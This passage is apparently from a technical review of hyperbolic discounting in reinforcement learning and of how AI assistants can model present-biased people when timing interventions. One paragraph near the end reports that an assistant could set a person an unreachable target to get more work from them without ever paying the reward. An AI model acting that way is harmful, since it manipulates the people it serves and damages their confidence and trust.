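Q(s, a) = E[Σ d(t) r_t] = E[Σ (∫ w(γ)γ^t dγ) r_t] = ∫ w(γ) E[Σ γ^t r_t] dγ = ∫ w(γ) Q_γ(s, a) dγ,

where Q_γ is the ordinary Q-value of that policy with discount factor γ. The third step swaps the sum and the integral, which is safe if the task ends after a limited number of steps. In the gym example, buying a membership, exercising and enjoying the benefits is worth −1 − 16γ + 30γ² to an exponential agent. With k = 1, this averages to −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, the value found earlier.

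Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009) used this idea to model animal behaviour, and their model reproduced hyperbolic discounting well in simulations of Mazur's adjusting-delay procedure. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) describes that model as a set of small agents, each with its own discount factor, that vote on the action. Fedus and colleagues instead trained one neural network with a separate output for each discount factor, and their agent acts on the weighted average of the outputs.

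A program can learn only a limited number of Q-values, so Fedus and colleagues replace the integral with a sum over selected discount factors, most of them close to 1. They also set a maximum factor, because learning can become unstable as γ approaches 1. This maximum gives distant rewards too little weight. With k = 1 and a maximum of 0.99, even an exact integral over the remaining factors would give a reward 100 steps away only 36% of its hyperbolic weight.

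### When each factor has its own best plan

The averaging formula is valid only if every Q-value in it describes the same policy. Fedus and colleagues state it for a fixed policy, but they learn the Q-values from experience using Q-learning. Standard Q-learning calculates each value as if the agent will later take whichever actions are best under the discount factor in use. Q-values learned with different discount factors can therefore describe different policies.

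Suppose that k = 1 and that, one step from now, the agent will choose between 60 units at once and 100 units two steps after that. Seen from now, the rewards are one and three steps away. Planning to take the 60 is worth 60/2 = 30, and planning to wait is worth 100/4 = 25, so the best single plan is worth 30. For an exponential component, the two plans are worth 60γ and 100γ³, and waiting is better if γ is above √0.6, or about 0.775. The average of the separate optima is therefore

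∫ 60γ dγ (from 0 to 0.775) + ∫ 100γ³ dγ (from 0.775 to 1) = 18 + 16 = 34.

No plan is worth 34, because the patient components are valued as if the agent will wait and the impatient ones as if it will take the 60, and it can't do both.

Suppose the agent can end the task immediately by accepting 32 units. Resolute, naive and sophisticated agents all accept, because each expects to take the 60 later and values that at 30. The averaging agent refuses, because it values the later choice at 34. One step later it compares 60 with 33.3 and takes the 60, which was worth only 30 when it refused the 32.

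This error can only overstate the value of a future choice, because each component's best plan is worth at least as much under that component as any shared plan. The error disappears if one plan is best for every component. In Sozou's model, the extra 4 units are the value of learning the true hazard rate before choosing. The averaging agent values the choice as if it will know the rate by then, although it won't.

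The mistake can also lead the agent to start something that the resolute, naive and sophisticated agents would all avoid. In the gym example, components with γ below 8/15 would skip the exercise, while the others would do it. The average of their separate optimal values after buying a membership is about 2.76, but the best single plan is worth only 2. If the membership cost 2.5 units, the averaging agent would buy it and then skip the exercise.

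A modeller can avoid the error by calculating every exponential value under the same policy, but has to choose which policy to use. A naive agent uses the values calculated under the plan that is best by its present weights, while a sophisticated agent uses those calculated under the policy it will actually follow. Cao and Wang (2026) take the second approach in *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization*.

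### Which agent acts on the averaged values?

Researchers disagree about what kind of agent the averaging method produces. Schultheis and colleagues criticise the method for ignoring elapsed time, which they believe makes it unable to model reversals. Cao and Wang list it among methods that aim at the policy of a precommitted, or resolute, agent. Lesmana and Pun (2021), in *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems*, write that it is unclear in what sense the resulting policy is optimal.

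Ignoring elapsed time is a defect if the aim is to find the best plan as judged from the start, but it doesn't prevent reversal. An agent that acts on averaged values applies the weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on starting from its current state, so in the original gym example it buys the membership and then goes home. The averaging agent is therefore most like the naive one, though the 2.5-unit membership shows that they differ. Lesmana and Pun's cautious description fits the averaging agent best.

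The weights can be made to depend on elapsed time quite easily. After n steps, the modeller multiplies the weight on each factor by γ^n. Since

∫ w(γ)γ^n γ^t dγ = 1/(1 + k(n + t)),

the agent now values a reward t steps away as it did at the start. Dividing by 1/(1 + kn) gives the updated weights of Sozou's agent. Fedus and colleagues have a particular reason to want these weights, because, like Sozou, they justify hyperbolic discounting by a constant but unknown hazard. If further choices lie ahead, the components still need a shared plan, and that plan may depend on time.

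### Pathworld and Atari

Fedus and colleagues did not test for preference reversal in their 2019 experiments. They invented a task called Pathworld, in which an agent chooses one of several paths and follows it until it reaches the end or dies. Path i gives a reward of i and is i² steps long, so longer paths give larger rewards but carry more risk. The agents learned to value the paths in a safe version of the task. The researchers then compared those values with the average reward in a dangerous version, in which each episode had its own hidden hazard rate, drawn from an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.05.

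The agent with the matching k of 0.05 estimated the value of the paths almost exactly, with a mean squared error of 0.002. Five agents that each used a single exponential factor had errors from 0.566 to 2.809. A factor of 0.975 was enough to choose the best path, but it undervalued long ones. For example, a path that gives a reward of 10 after 100 steps is worth about 1.67 with hyperbolic discounting but about 0.80 with this factor.

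The hyperbolic agent's advantage was smaller when its assumptions about the hazard were wrong. Doubling k gave an error of 0.493. Halving it gave 0.814, which was worse than the best exponential agent. When the hazard rates came from a uniform distribution, the hyperbolic agent's error was 0.235, compared with 0.266 for an exponential agent with a discount factor of 0.975.

Pathworld can't produce a preference reversal, because the agent chooses a path once and can't revise that choice. It also can't show the error in averaging separate optima, because after that choice the future is the same for every discount factor.

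The Atari experiments did involve long sequences of decisions. Fedus and colleagues added their method to Rainbow, then a strong game-playing agent, and scores improved on 14 of 19 randomly selected games. A version that learned the same set of Q-values but chose its actions using a single exponential discount factor did about as well. The improvement therefore seems to have come from learning several values at once, which can help a network represent the game, rather than from acting on hyperbolic values.

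### Why two exponentials are easier

Quasi-hyperbolic discounting is also an average of exponential weights, but it needs only two factors. The factor 0 has a weight of 1 − β, and the factor δ has a weight of β. The average is 1 at a delay of zero and βδ^t at any later delay t.

In this case, averaging the separate optima gives exactly the right value. A component with a factor of 0 cares only about the immediate reward, so it accepts any later plan, including the one that is best for δ. The value of an action to a resolute agent is therefore

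Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + βδ E[V(s′)],

where V is the most that an ordinary exponential discounter with factor δ could earn from the next state. Eshwar (2025), in *Teaching Precommitted Agents*, uses this structure to learn the resolute agent's plan from experience. The agent chooses its first action by the formula above and then follows the exponential discounter's best policy for ever.

The algorithm keeps two tables of Q-values, one for the exponential discounter and one for the first action. It needs no model of the transition probabilities, and Eshwar proves that it converges. But in each round it samples the result of every action in every state, which is impractical in a large task.

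*Reinforcement Learning with Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* (Eshwar, Motwani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the three kinds of agent behave differently. In state 1, the agent can either take a reward of 2 and have an even chance of moving to state 2, or take nothing and move there for certain. In state 2, it receives a reward of 17 and returns to state 1. The task never ends, and the discounting parameters are β = 0.5 and δ = 0.8.

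If the agent expects to take nothing on every later visit to state 1, taking the 2 now is worth 19.0 and taking nothing is worth 18.9. A resolute agent that starts in state 1 takes the 2 once and never again. A naive agent makes this plan anew at every visit, so it always takes the 2, and its outcome is worth less than 17.

A sophisticated agent can't settle on either action. If it will always take nothing later, it should take the 2 now, but if it will always take the 2 later, it does slightly better by taking nothing now. The only stationary solution is to choose randomly. If the agent will take each action half the time, both are worth 18 now, so it has no reason to change. In a task that must end within a fixed number of steps, a sophisticated agent never needs to randomise, because it can work backwards from the end.

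### Learning what a sophisticated agent will do

Ordinary Q-learning isn't enough to learn the random policy, because once both actions have a value of 18, the values don't determine how often the agent should choose each one. Eshwar and colleagues therefore learn the policy separately from the values.

To learn the values, they correct the Bellman equation. For a fixed policy, the value of the next step gives the next reward full weight, when today's agent would multiply it by β. They subtract the difference:

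Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a) + δQ(s′, a′) − (1 − β)δR(s′, a′)].

In the gym example with β = 0.5 and δ = 1, exercising is worth −1 once inside. The value of buying and then exercising is therefore −1 + (−1) − 0.5(−16) = 6, which matches a direct calculation from the door.

The policy part of the algorithm makes actions with above-average values more likely, and it adjusts faster than the values do. When the current policy favours taking the 2, the values gradually come to favour taking nothing, and the policy then shifts back. In the example, this leads to the even mixture. In general, the algorithm may not converge, but if it does, it has found a sophisticated policy. This guarantee is weaker than Eshwar's later one for resolute agents. In simulated stock control, the algorithm found various equilibria, so a modeller can't assume that a person would follow the one it finds.

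An algorithm can find an equilibrium only if one exists. According to *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting*, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2021) studied when such tasks have an equilibrium in which each self uses the same, possibly random, rule. Their result is about the sophisticated agent and doesn't provide a way to learn the policy.

Lesmana and Pun avoid some of these difficulties by giving the task a fixed deadline. Their algorithm, backward policy iteration, starts with any policy and revises it from the last date to the first. At each date, it evaluates the available actions using the policy it has revised for later dates. It changes an action only if another is strictly better, and repeats the process until the policy stops changing.

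The rule about ties is necessary because a later self's choice between equally good actions can matter to an earlier self. In the gym example with benefits of 32, the agent is indifferent between exercising and going home once inside, but buying the membership is worthwhile only if it will exercise. If the algorithm kept switching between the two, the best action at the door would keep switching too, and the algorithm might never stop.

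With finitely many states and actions, Lesmana and Pun prove that the algorithm stops at a sophisticated policy. If it always picks the best action at each date, the first pass finds the policy and the second confirms it. The algorithm needs extra memory because it also records the expected rewards at each later date. Even when discounting is the only source of inconsistency, it needs a separate record for each pair of a present and a future date, as Yu and Ho's model does. Lesmana and Pun also develop versions that learn from sampled experience, but they test them on an investment problem in which the inconsistency comes from the investor's attitude to risk, so their experiments don't show how well the method learns hyperbolic behaviour.

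Cao and Wang return to tasks without an end. Their algorithm alternates between calculating and averaging the current policy's exponential values and updating the policy to favour better actions. A small bonus for randomness keeps the policy from changing too abruptly. They prove that, if discounting is strong enough, the policy quickly approaches one from which no later self could gain much by deviating. A smaller bonus brings the final policy closer to an exact equilibrium but makes convergence harder to guarantee. The proof also requires the discount weights to have a finite sum, which rules out the plain hyperbola.

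When discounting is weak, the algorithm can cycle between policies instead of converging. In Cao and Wang's example, staying in a bad state costs 2 units per step, and the agent can pay 4 more to be sure of leaving. It discounts by the average of 0.99^t and 0.01^t. If its current policy is to stay, future costs come to about 51 units, so the update changes the policy to leaving now. If its current policy is to leave, one more step in the bad state costs only about 3 units, which is less than the extra 4 for leaving now, so the update has the agent stay now and leave later. Staying is then the current policy again, and the cycle repeats. An equilibrium exists in which the agent leaves about half the time, but the updates keep overshooting it.

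The difficulty may not be specific to these algorithms. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* examines sophisticated agents whose discount factor changes with calendar time. It proves that deciding whether such an agent has an equilibrium that starts with a given action is EXPTIME-hard, so the worst-case time grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the task. An exponential discounter's best policy can be found in polynomial time. The proof shows that playing against one's later selves can make planning much harder, though it doesn't cover hyperbolic discounting. The paper also gives an algorithm for finding approximate equilibria.

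None of these newer algorithms is designed for naive agents. Lesmana and Pun mention the policy a naive agent follows, which takes the first action of each successive best plan, but set it aside because it lacks theoretical guarantees. That is a good reason not to build such an agent, but it doesn't justify leaving naive behaviour out of a model of people, since experiments suggest that many people underestimate their own present bias. For quasi-hyperbolic discounting, a modeller can get the naive policy from Eshwar's two tables without extra computation, by using the rule for the first action in every state instead of only once.

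## What happens when an assistant's model of a person omits replanning?

An assistant that only needs to predict a person's next action can often decide when to help without modelling replanning. It has more trouble when the best help depends on what the person intends to do later, because the person may end up acting differently. In *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions*, Moore, Nofshin and colleagues (2025) simulated people who were hyperbolic discounters and found that the AI gave better help when it used a simpler exponential model of them instead of a hyperbolic one.

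### A person inside the AI's environment

Moore and colleagues used the framework of Nofshin and Swaroop, in which the person and the AI each have an MDP. In physical therapy, for example, the person decides whether to do the exercises. The AI observes the person's current state and last action, then decides whether to intervene. The person's MDP is part of the AI's environment, because the AI affects the world only by changing how likely the person is to take each action.

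An intervention changes the person's MDP for only one step. It can make the effort less unpleasant, for example by offering a badge, or make the person more patient by raising γ. To raise γ, Nofshin and Swaroop suggest episodic future thinking, in which people imagine a future event as if it were happening now. The AI receives a reward when the person reaches the goal and a penalty when the person gives up or the AI intervenes.

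In the basic version, the person discounts exponentially and moves along a chain of states towards the goal. Nofshin and Swaroop prove that the AI's best policy divides this chain into at most three stretches. Far from the goal, the AI does nothing, because no intervention would work or because the person would need too many. In the middle it intervenes, and near the goal the person carries on unaided. For example, for a person with a γ of 0.1 and a penalty of 2 units for each effort, the AI helps only at the last step before the goal. If the penalty is 0.3 units, it helps in the first four states and leaves the last step to the person.

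A hyperbolic discounter who has to pass a temptation may need help in the opposite order, with none while the temptation is distant and some when it is close. Nofshin and Swaroop left hyperbolic discounting for future work, though they did simulate people whose γ varied randomly from step to step. The AI still did better than the alternatives when the variation was small, but lost its advantage when the variation was large. Random variation is a poor substitute for hyperbolic discounting because a hyperbolic discounter's impatience changes with distance in a predictable direction.

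### A substitute discount factor

Moore and colleagues modeled the person as a hyperbolic discounter, so an intervention now lowers the discount rate k. In their tasks, the person ends up either at a goal with a reward of 1 or at a distractor with a smaller reward. The person may choose the distractor because it is closer.

An AI that models this person as exponential can err by missing an intervention that an AI with the correct hyperbolic model would make, or by making one that the other AI would not. Moore and colleagues consider a missed intervention worse, because the person then fails to reach the goal, whereas an unnecessary one is only annoying. They therefore looked for the largest γ that never causes a missed intervention.

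Call the smaller reward a and the larger b, as in the formula for the switching point. The smaller reward is t steps away and the larger arrives D steps after it. The hyperbolic person prefers the smaller reward, or is indifferent, when

a/b ≥ (1 + kt)/(1 + k(t + D)),

and an exponential agent does so when a/b ≥ γ^D. To be safe, the exponential model has to predict the smaller reward whenever the person would choose it. This is true for all a and b if

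γ^D ≤ (1 + kt)/(1 + k(t + D)).

The right-hand side is smallest when t = 0, where it equals 1/(1 + kD). Since (1 + k)^D is at least 1 + kD for any whole number of steps, the factor

γ = 1/(1 + k)

is safe for every t and D. No larger fixed factor is safe in every task, because with t = 0 and D = 1 the condition is exactly γ ≤ 1/(1 + k). This factor is the first hyperbolic weight, d(1), applied again at every step.

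Economists more often use exp(−k). Sozou's model, in which the hazard is unknown and has average k, gives this factor if we treat the hazard as known to equal k. It is always lower than 1/(1 + k), because e^k is greater than 1 + k.

| k | 1/(1 + k) | exp(−k) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.909 | 0.905 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.368 |
| 5 | 0.167 | 0.007 |

The lower factor is also safe, but it leads to more unnecessary interventions. Suppose k = 1 and the person can take 60 units now or a larger reward two steps later. The person will wait for any reward above 180 units. An AI that uses a factor of 0.5 predicts waiting only above 240 units, and one that uses 0.368 only above 443. If the reward is between 180 units and the AI's threshold, the AI intervenes even though the person would have waited anyway.

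The gap between the two factors depends on how long a step is. If k is 1 per week, the first factor, 1/(1 + k), is 0.5 per week. If the modeller uses days instead, k is 1/7 and the factor is 0.875 per day, or 0.39 per week. As the steps get shorter, the weekly factor approaches exp(−1), or 0.37. The advantage of 1/(1 + k) therefore depends on people making decisions only once per step.

The guarantee against missed interventions also requires that the AI know k, that every action have only one possible result, that effort along the way carry no penalty, and that the person always choose the option they value more. The AI must also assume that an intervention makes the person completely patient, with γ = 1, since otherwise it might withhold help that it wrongly considers too weak. In the proof, the AI withholds help only if the person doesn't need it or it wouldn't work. In Nofshin and Swaroop's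 framework, the AI may also withhold help because the penalty for intervening is too high, so the guarantee requires a low penalty too.

Even then, the person may not reach the goal. When the 60 units are available immediately and the alternative is 100 units two steps later, the person waits only if an intervention lowers k from 1 to below one third. If it lowers k only to 0.5, the 100 is worth 50 and the person still takes the 60. An AI that assumes complete patience would still make this ineffective intervention, which an AI that knew the outcome would avoid.

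### What the simulations found

Moore and colleagues relaxed several of these conditions in simulations. They generated 1,000 random MDPs with 8 to 20 states and two actions, and ran each five times for 100 episodes. The distractor was worth between 0.1 and 0.5, each step towards either reward carried a small penalty, and k ranged from 0.1 to 5. The simulated people usually chose the action they valued more. The AI gained 1 if the person reached the goal and lost 1 if they reached the distractor. Each intervention reduced its reward by 0.1 according to the main text, or 0.2 according to the appendix.

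In every method except the oracle and the one that always intervened, the AI had to learn from experience where each action led. The methods also differed in the assumed strength of an intervention.

| Method | Discounting in the AI's model | Assumed effect of an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle, which knew the transitions | True hyperbola | True effect |
| Hyperbolic approximation | Average over 500 sampled exponential factors | True effect |
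| Safe factor | 1/(1 + k) | Complete patience |
| Mean hazard | exp(−k) | Complete patience |
| Larger factor | 1/(1 + k) + 0.2 | Complete patience |
| Learned factor | γ estimated from behaviour | Estimated from behaviour |
| Always intervene | None | None |

The exponential methods earned more than the hyperbolic approximation. The factor 1/(1 + k) gave the best balance between intervening unnecessarily and missing interventions that people needed. The rate of unnecessary interventions was 0.8 when always intervening, 0.075 with exp(−k), and lower still with 1/(1 + k). However, 1/(1 + k) missed more of the needed interventions than exp(−k) did. For the most patient people, those with the smallest k, exp(−k) did slightly better than 1/(1 + k).

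Estimating γ from behaviour did worse than fixing it, mainly when the goal was close. When the goal was far away, the estimated factor was higher than 1/(1 + k) and the fixed factor lost some of its advantage. We would expect this because a hyperbolic discounter looks more patient from a distance. Moore and colleagues suggest starting with 1/(1 + k) and adjusting it as data accumulate.

The hyperbolic approximation also took several orders of magnitude more computation because it had to solve the task for many discount factors. Using 2,000 samples instead of 500, or a different method of averaging, did not eliminate the difference in reward. The main results were the same when the simulated world was partly random.

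The hyperbolic approximation predicted people's values more accurately than the exponential models did, yet it missed more of the interventions those people needed. It did as well as the oracle when Moore and colleagues gave it the true transitions, so the averaging error described earlier seems to have mattered little here, although the approximation did worse when the simulated people always chose their best action.

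The likely explanation is that a missed intervention could turn a gain of 1 into a loss of 1, while an unnecessary one lost only 0.1. Intervening was therefore worthwhile if it had more than about a 5% chance of changing the outcome. But the AI planned as if its estimates of the transitions were exact. A model that exaggerates the person's impatience makes the AI more cautious, which compensates for ignoring the possible error in those estimates. Once the AI knows the transitions, it no longer needs the extra caution.

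The design favoured cautious methods in two other ways. Every episode began in a state where the best policy was to intervene. The fixed exponential methods assumed that interventions produced complete patience, while the hyperbolic approximation used the interventions' true effect and could wrongly predict that help would be too weak. Moore and colleagues did not test a hyperbolic model that assumed complete patience or used an exaggerated k. The results are good evidence that caution helps when an AI is still learning about the task, but an equally cautious hyperbolic model might have done just as well.

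### Does the simulated person reverse?

Moore and colleagues write that they did not include preference reversal, because this would require replanning. They attribute reversal to the person's policy being time-dependent. But their own formula already produces reversals. It gives a reward r at the end of a path of ℓ steps the value

r/(1 + k(ℓ − 1)),

and they measure ℓ from the person's current state. The person therefore counts delays from zero in every state, as a naive agent does.

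A short chain shows the reversal. Suppose a person with k = 1 can stay at home for 16 units now or set out on a walk. After three steps, the walk reaches a shop, where they can take 60 units immediately or continue for two more steps to get 100. Dividing these rewards by 100 gives a task of the kind Moore and colleagues study, with a goal worth 1 and distractors worth 0.16 and 0.6.

| Where the person is | Value of staying at home | Value of the 60 | Value of the 100 | Choice |
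|---|---|---|---|---|
| At home | 16.0 | 15.0 | 16.7 | Sets out for the 100 |
| At the shop | Not available | 60.0 | 33.3 | Takes the 60 |

The 60 is worth less to the person than staying at home, so they set out only because they intend to get the 100. At the shop they take the 60. This is a preference reversal, but the person follows the stationary policy "at home, set out; at the shop, take the 60." The random tasks in the simulations could produce the same kind of reversal whenever the path to the goal led past the distractor.

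The model doesn't record what the person intends. The value of 16.7 at home depends on a plan to walk past the shop, but the AI uses only the probability of each action in the person's current state. With those probabilities, it can predict that the person will take the 60 at the shop and time an intervention for that moment, but it can't represent the person at home sincerely expecting to walk past. Yu and Ho's value function, with its two time indices, can represent that expectation, and Moore and colleagues mention it as a way to include replanning.

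They also note that modelling replanning would let an AI consider commitment. It is unclear whether an AI with an exponential model of the person could plan for commitment, because people's willingness to commit depends on what they want in advance, not only on what they will do at the shop.

Calculating hyperbolic values more accurately would not necessarily solve this problem. The agent in *Decoupling Time and Risk* outscored an agent using the averaging method in 36 of 50 Atari games. But it does so by keeping its preferences consistent over time, so as a model of a person it would be resolute and walk past the shop.

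### When does the person intend to wait?

Suppose a person with k = 1 must choose between 60 units and 100 units two steps later. The substitute discount factor is 0.5, so the 100 is worth 0.5² × 100 = 25 when the 60 is available. An exponential agent's preference doesn't change with how far away the rewards are, so the AI always predicts the 60. It therefore cannot tell when a hyperbolic person intends to wait.

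Moore and colleagues also derive a different factor for each state, by taking the largest γ that is safe at that particular distance:

γ = ((1 + kt)/(1 + k(t + D)))^(1/D).

| Steps until the 60 | Hyperbolic person prefers | Largest safe factor at this distance | Prediction with that factor | Prediction with γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.920 | 100 | 60 |
| 3 | 100 | 0.816 | 100 | 60 |
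| 2 | Neither | 0.775 | Neither | 60 |
| 1 | 60 | 0.707 | 60 | 60 |
| 0 | 60 | 0.577 | 60 | 60 |

The changing discount factor reproduces the preference switch exactly, because it makes the exponential comparison match the hyperbolic one at each distance. However, setting the factor requires the distances to both rewards, which aren't available while the AI is still learning the transitions. The method also needs a different exponential agent for every distance, so it loses much of the simplicity that made the substitute attractive.

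No fixed factor can reproduce the switch, and one above about 0.775 would make the AI miss the moment when the person needs help.

The same problem affects every pair of rewards that can produce a reversal. A hyperbolic discounter can reverse only if b is less than a(1 + kD). The substitute predicts the smaller reward whenever b is less than a(1 + k)^D, which is never lower than a(1 + kD). So whenever a reversal is possible, the substitute predicts the smaller reward at every distance. As a result, the AI doesn't miss interventions, but it also can't infer that the person ever intended to wait.

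In the simulations, this mistake would add only a penalty of 0.1 for an unnecessary intervention. For the person at home, an AI that models them with γ = 0.5 calculates a value of 16 for staying, 7.5 for the reward of 60 and 3.1 for the reward of 100. It wrongly predicts that they will stay, so it intervenes to get them to leave. It then intervenes again at the shop, where they do need help.

Unnecessary interventions may do lasting harm to real people. *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* (Pulick, Carpenter and colleagues, 2026) models a patient's capacity to engage with treatment, which can fall after a recommendation whether or not the patient follows it. Following a recommendation can also tire the patient or help them form a habit. The paper's simulated patients are based on data from a trial of ways to reduce sitting at work. Simple methods worked well enough for some of them,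 but planning for these lasting effects reduced the average loss in the worst cases to between a third and a half of the next-best method's.

### When replanning changes the best help

In *Delta Matters*, Akagi and Kurashima (2026) study tasks in which a person must make a certain amount of progress by a deadline to earn a reward. The person discounts quasi-hyperbolically and makes a new plan at every step. Doing twice as much work in one step is more than twice as hard, so it is better to spread the work out.

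Suppose the person has two days to complete six hours of work and will receive 28 units on the third day if they finish. The disutility of a day's work is the square of the hours worked, and β = 0.5 and δ = 1. On the first day, the best plan is to work two hours that day and four the next. Its discounted disutility is 2² + ½(4²) = 12, which is less than the discounted reward of 14. On the second day, four hours of work has a disutility of 16 and the reward is still worth 14, so the person gives up.

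If an assistant can choose the target, the best choice depends on its model of the person.

| Assistant's model of the person | Highest target it expects the person to reach | What the person actually does |
|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 7.5 hours | Never starts |
| Exponential, γ = 0.5 | 4.6 hours | Completes 4.6 hours |
| Quasi-hyperbolic and replanning | 5.6 hours | Completes 5.6 hours |

The second row uses the person's first discount weight as a constant factor, as Moore and colleagues do with 1/(1 + k). The assistant again avoids failure but underestimates the person, here by about an hour of work. Akagi and Kurashima prove that an exponential discounter never abandons such a task midway, whatever its discount factor, so an assistant with an exponential model can't predict that a person will start and then give up.

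An assistant that foresees replanning could also misuse that knowledge. Akagi and Kurashima show that setting a present-biased person an unreachable target can sometimes get more work from them than setting an achievable one, without ever giving them the reward. They warn that repeated failure could damage people's confidence and their trust in whoever sets the targets. *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent* (2026) also models a person who reconsiders the route at every step, and studies ways to help, such as removing distracting tasks or adding shortcuts.

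### Evidence from real people

All the people in Moore and colleagues' experiments were simulated, and the AI knew each person's k exactly. For real people, Moore and colleagues suggest estimating k from a questionnaire about money. This calls for caution because, as discussed earlier, researchers who fitted k to people's choices about money could not reliably predict those people's preference reversals.

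Measured discounting is also only weakly related to exercise, one of the main applications. *Exploring the relationship between delay discounting and physical activity* cites an earlier correlation of 0.12 between people's concern for the future and how much they exercise, and reports results that agree with it. A correlation of that size accounts for about 1.4% of the variation in how much people exercise.

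The choice of substitute may also matter less than the simulations suggest. Halevy's students had an average k of about 0.037 per week for money, which makes both 1/(1 + k) and exp(−k) about 0.96. The two factors differ noticeably only when people are much more impatient or the steps are much longer.

There is better evidence that an intervention can make people more patient for a while. *Episodic Future Thinking as an Intervention for Alcohol Use Disorder* (Fontes, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 64 adults to episodic future thinking or a control exercise. The technique reduced discounting in the short term, and daily use reduced the number of drinks per day, while the control exercise did not. The review *It will be worth it, in the end* cites a meta-analysis in which the technique improved health-related choices as much as choices about money. Neither source tests whether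 an AI can choose the right times to use it.

Some researchers are beginning to test AI interventions on people. Nofshin (2025), in *Human Models for Planning Behavioral Interventions with Reinforcement Learning*, describes an ongoing study of whether its framework helps people learn a language. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) studies when an AI should override a chess player's move, but its model doesn't discount future rewards. To find out whether leaving out replanning matters, researchers would also have to ask people what they plan to do and check whether they do it, because a model that includes intentions and one that omits them can predict the same actions.

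## How can an assistant plan around a person who replans?

An assistant can plan around a person who replans by predicting what the person will do in each state under each kind of help, and treating those predictions as part of its environment. The assistant's planning problem is then an ordinary MDP, even though the person discounts hyperbolically. The problem gets harder when the assistant doesn't know the person's discount parameter k, or when the person adjusts to the help they expect.

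### The assistant's planning problem

The method has four steps:

1. For each state and each kind of help, calculate how much the person will value each action on arriving there, counting delays from that moment.
2. Turn these values into a probability for each action. In the simplest case, the person always takes the action they value most.
3. Combine these with the transition probabilities of the task. If h is the help and a is the person's action, the assistant's transition probabilities are P(s′ | s, h) = Σ P(a | s, h) P(s′ | s, a), summed over a.
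4. Solve this new MDP for the best help in each state.

If the assistant itself discounts exponentially or not at all, it can use the ordinary Bellman equation in step 4. The person's hyperbolic weights are used only in step 1.

The person with k = 1 can stay at home for 16 units or walk three steps to a shop, where they can have 60 units immediately or 100 two steps later. Suppose the assistant tries to maximise the person's total undiscounted reward minus the cost of its help. At the shop, the person values the 60 at 60 and the 100 at 33.3, so an immediate bonus of 26.7 for waiting is just enough to make them wait. The assistant could instead remove the 60 before the person leaves home, at a cost of, say, 5.

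| Help | Naive person | Assistant's total | Sophisticated person | Assistant's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Sets out, takes the 60 | 60 | Stays at home | 16 |
| Surprise bonus at the shop | Sets out, waits | 73.3 | Stays at home | 16 |
| Bonus announced in advance | Sets out, waits | 73.3 | Sets out, waits | 73.3 |
| The 60 removed in advance | Sets out, waits | 95 | Sets out, waits | 95 |

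Without help, the sophisticated person stays at home because they foresee taking the 60, which is worth only 15 from home. A surprise bonus comes too late to change that decision. If the assistant announces the bonus in advance, setting out is worth 26.7/4 + 100/6 = 23.3, so the person goes. The naive person already expects to wait, so announcing the bonus makes no difference to them.

When the person responds to announced help, the assistant can no longer treat each state separately. Its plan for the shop affects what the person does at home, so it has to choose a whole policy and predict the person's response to it. It also has to keep its promises, or the person will stop believing them.

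### What the state has to include

In the example, the state only needs to include where the person is. If there is a deadline, it also needs the time remaining.

The state must also include any commitment the person has already made. Someone at the shop takes the 60 if it is available and walks on if they gave it up earlier, so "at the shop" has to be split into two states. The state also has to include any bonus the assistant has promised and the assistant's remaining budget.

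If the assistant doesn't know k, it needs to track its beliefs about k. Suppose k is either 1 or 0.2. With k = 0.2, the person values the 100 at 71.4 when they reach the shop and waits without help. Offering the bonus always costs 26.7, but it gains 40 only if k = 1. For a single visit, the assistant should therefore offer it only if the probability that k = 1 is above two thirds.

If the person will visit the shop repeatedly, the assistant can do better by withholding the bonus once to learn k. Suppose the probability that k = 1 is 0.8. Offering the bonus every time earns 73.3 per visit. Withholding it once earns 68 on average on that visit, but the person's choice reveals k, so each later visit earns 78.7 on average. Withholding the bonus once breaks even after two visits and is better over three or more. To plan this, the assistant includes its belief about k in the state and updates that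 belief by Bayes' rule after each choice.

An assistant can tell whether a person is naive or sophisticated from their choice at home, because only the naive person sets out. At the shop, both would take the 60 unless helped. An assistant that watches people only at the moment of temptation therefore can't learn whether to announce its help in advance.

### Changing rewards and nudging

In *Environment Design for Biased Decision Makers*, Yu and Ho study two ways a designer with a limited budget can influence a person who replans. The designer can either change the rewards before the person starts or offer an extra incentive at the moment of choice, which Yu and Ho call a nudge.

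The extra reward these changes require depends on when the person receives it. At the shop, a designer could raise the 100 by 80, to 180, or offer 26.7 immediately for waiting. The immediate reward is a third of the size because the person gives a reward two steps away only a third of its full weight.

Yu and Ho prove that finding the best changes to the rewards is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Changing one reward can alter the person's plans in many states, so the designer has to solve the person's planning problem again for each possible set of changes. To get an approximate solution, Yu and Ho assume that the person usually, but not always, chooses their most valued action. The person's behaviour then changes smoothly with the rewards, so an algorithm can improve the design in small steps.

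Nudges are easier because, in this model, the person doesn't expect them. A nudge at one state leaves the values of actions elsewhere unchanged, so the designer can calculate its cost in advance. To get the person to take action a at date t instead of their preferred action, the designer pays the difference between the two Q-values:

c(s, a, t) = Q(s, preferred action, t) − Q(s, a, t).

Let φ(s, a, t) be the probability that the person is in state s at date t and takes action a. If R is the designer's reward and B the budget, the designer's problem is to

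maximise Σ R(s, a) φ(s, a, t), subject to Σ c(s, a, t) φ(s, a, t) ≤ B.

Further constraints make the probabilities consistent with the starting state and the transition probabilities. The objective and constraints are all linear in φ, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. The solution may include random choices, and spending has to stay within the budget only on average. For example, with a budget of 13.3 for the person at the shop, the designer would offer the bonus of 26.7 on half of the visits.

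The linear program is built on the assumption that the person can't foresee bonuses, so it stops being accurate if they learn to expect nudges. The sophisticated person at home would then set out because of the bonus. Someone might even approach a temptation to get the bonus for resisting it.

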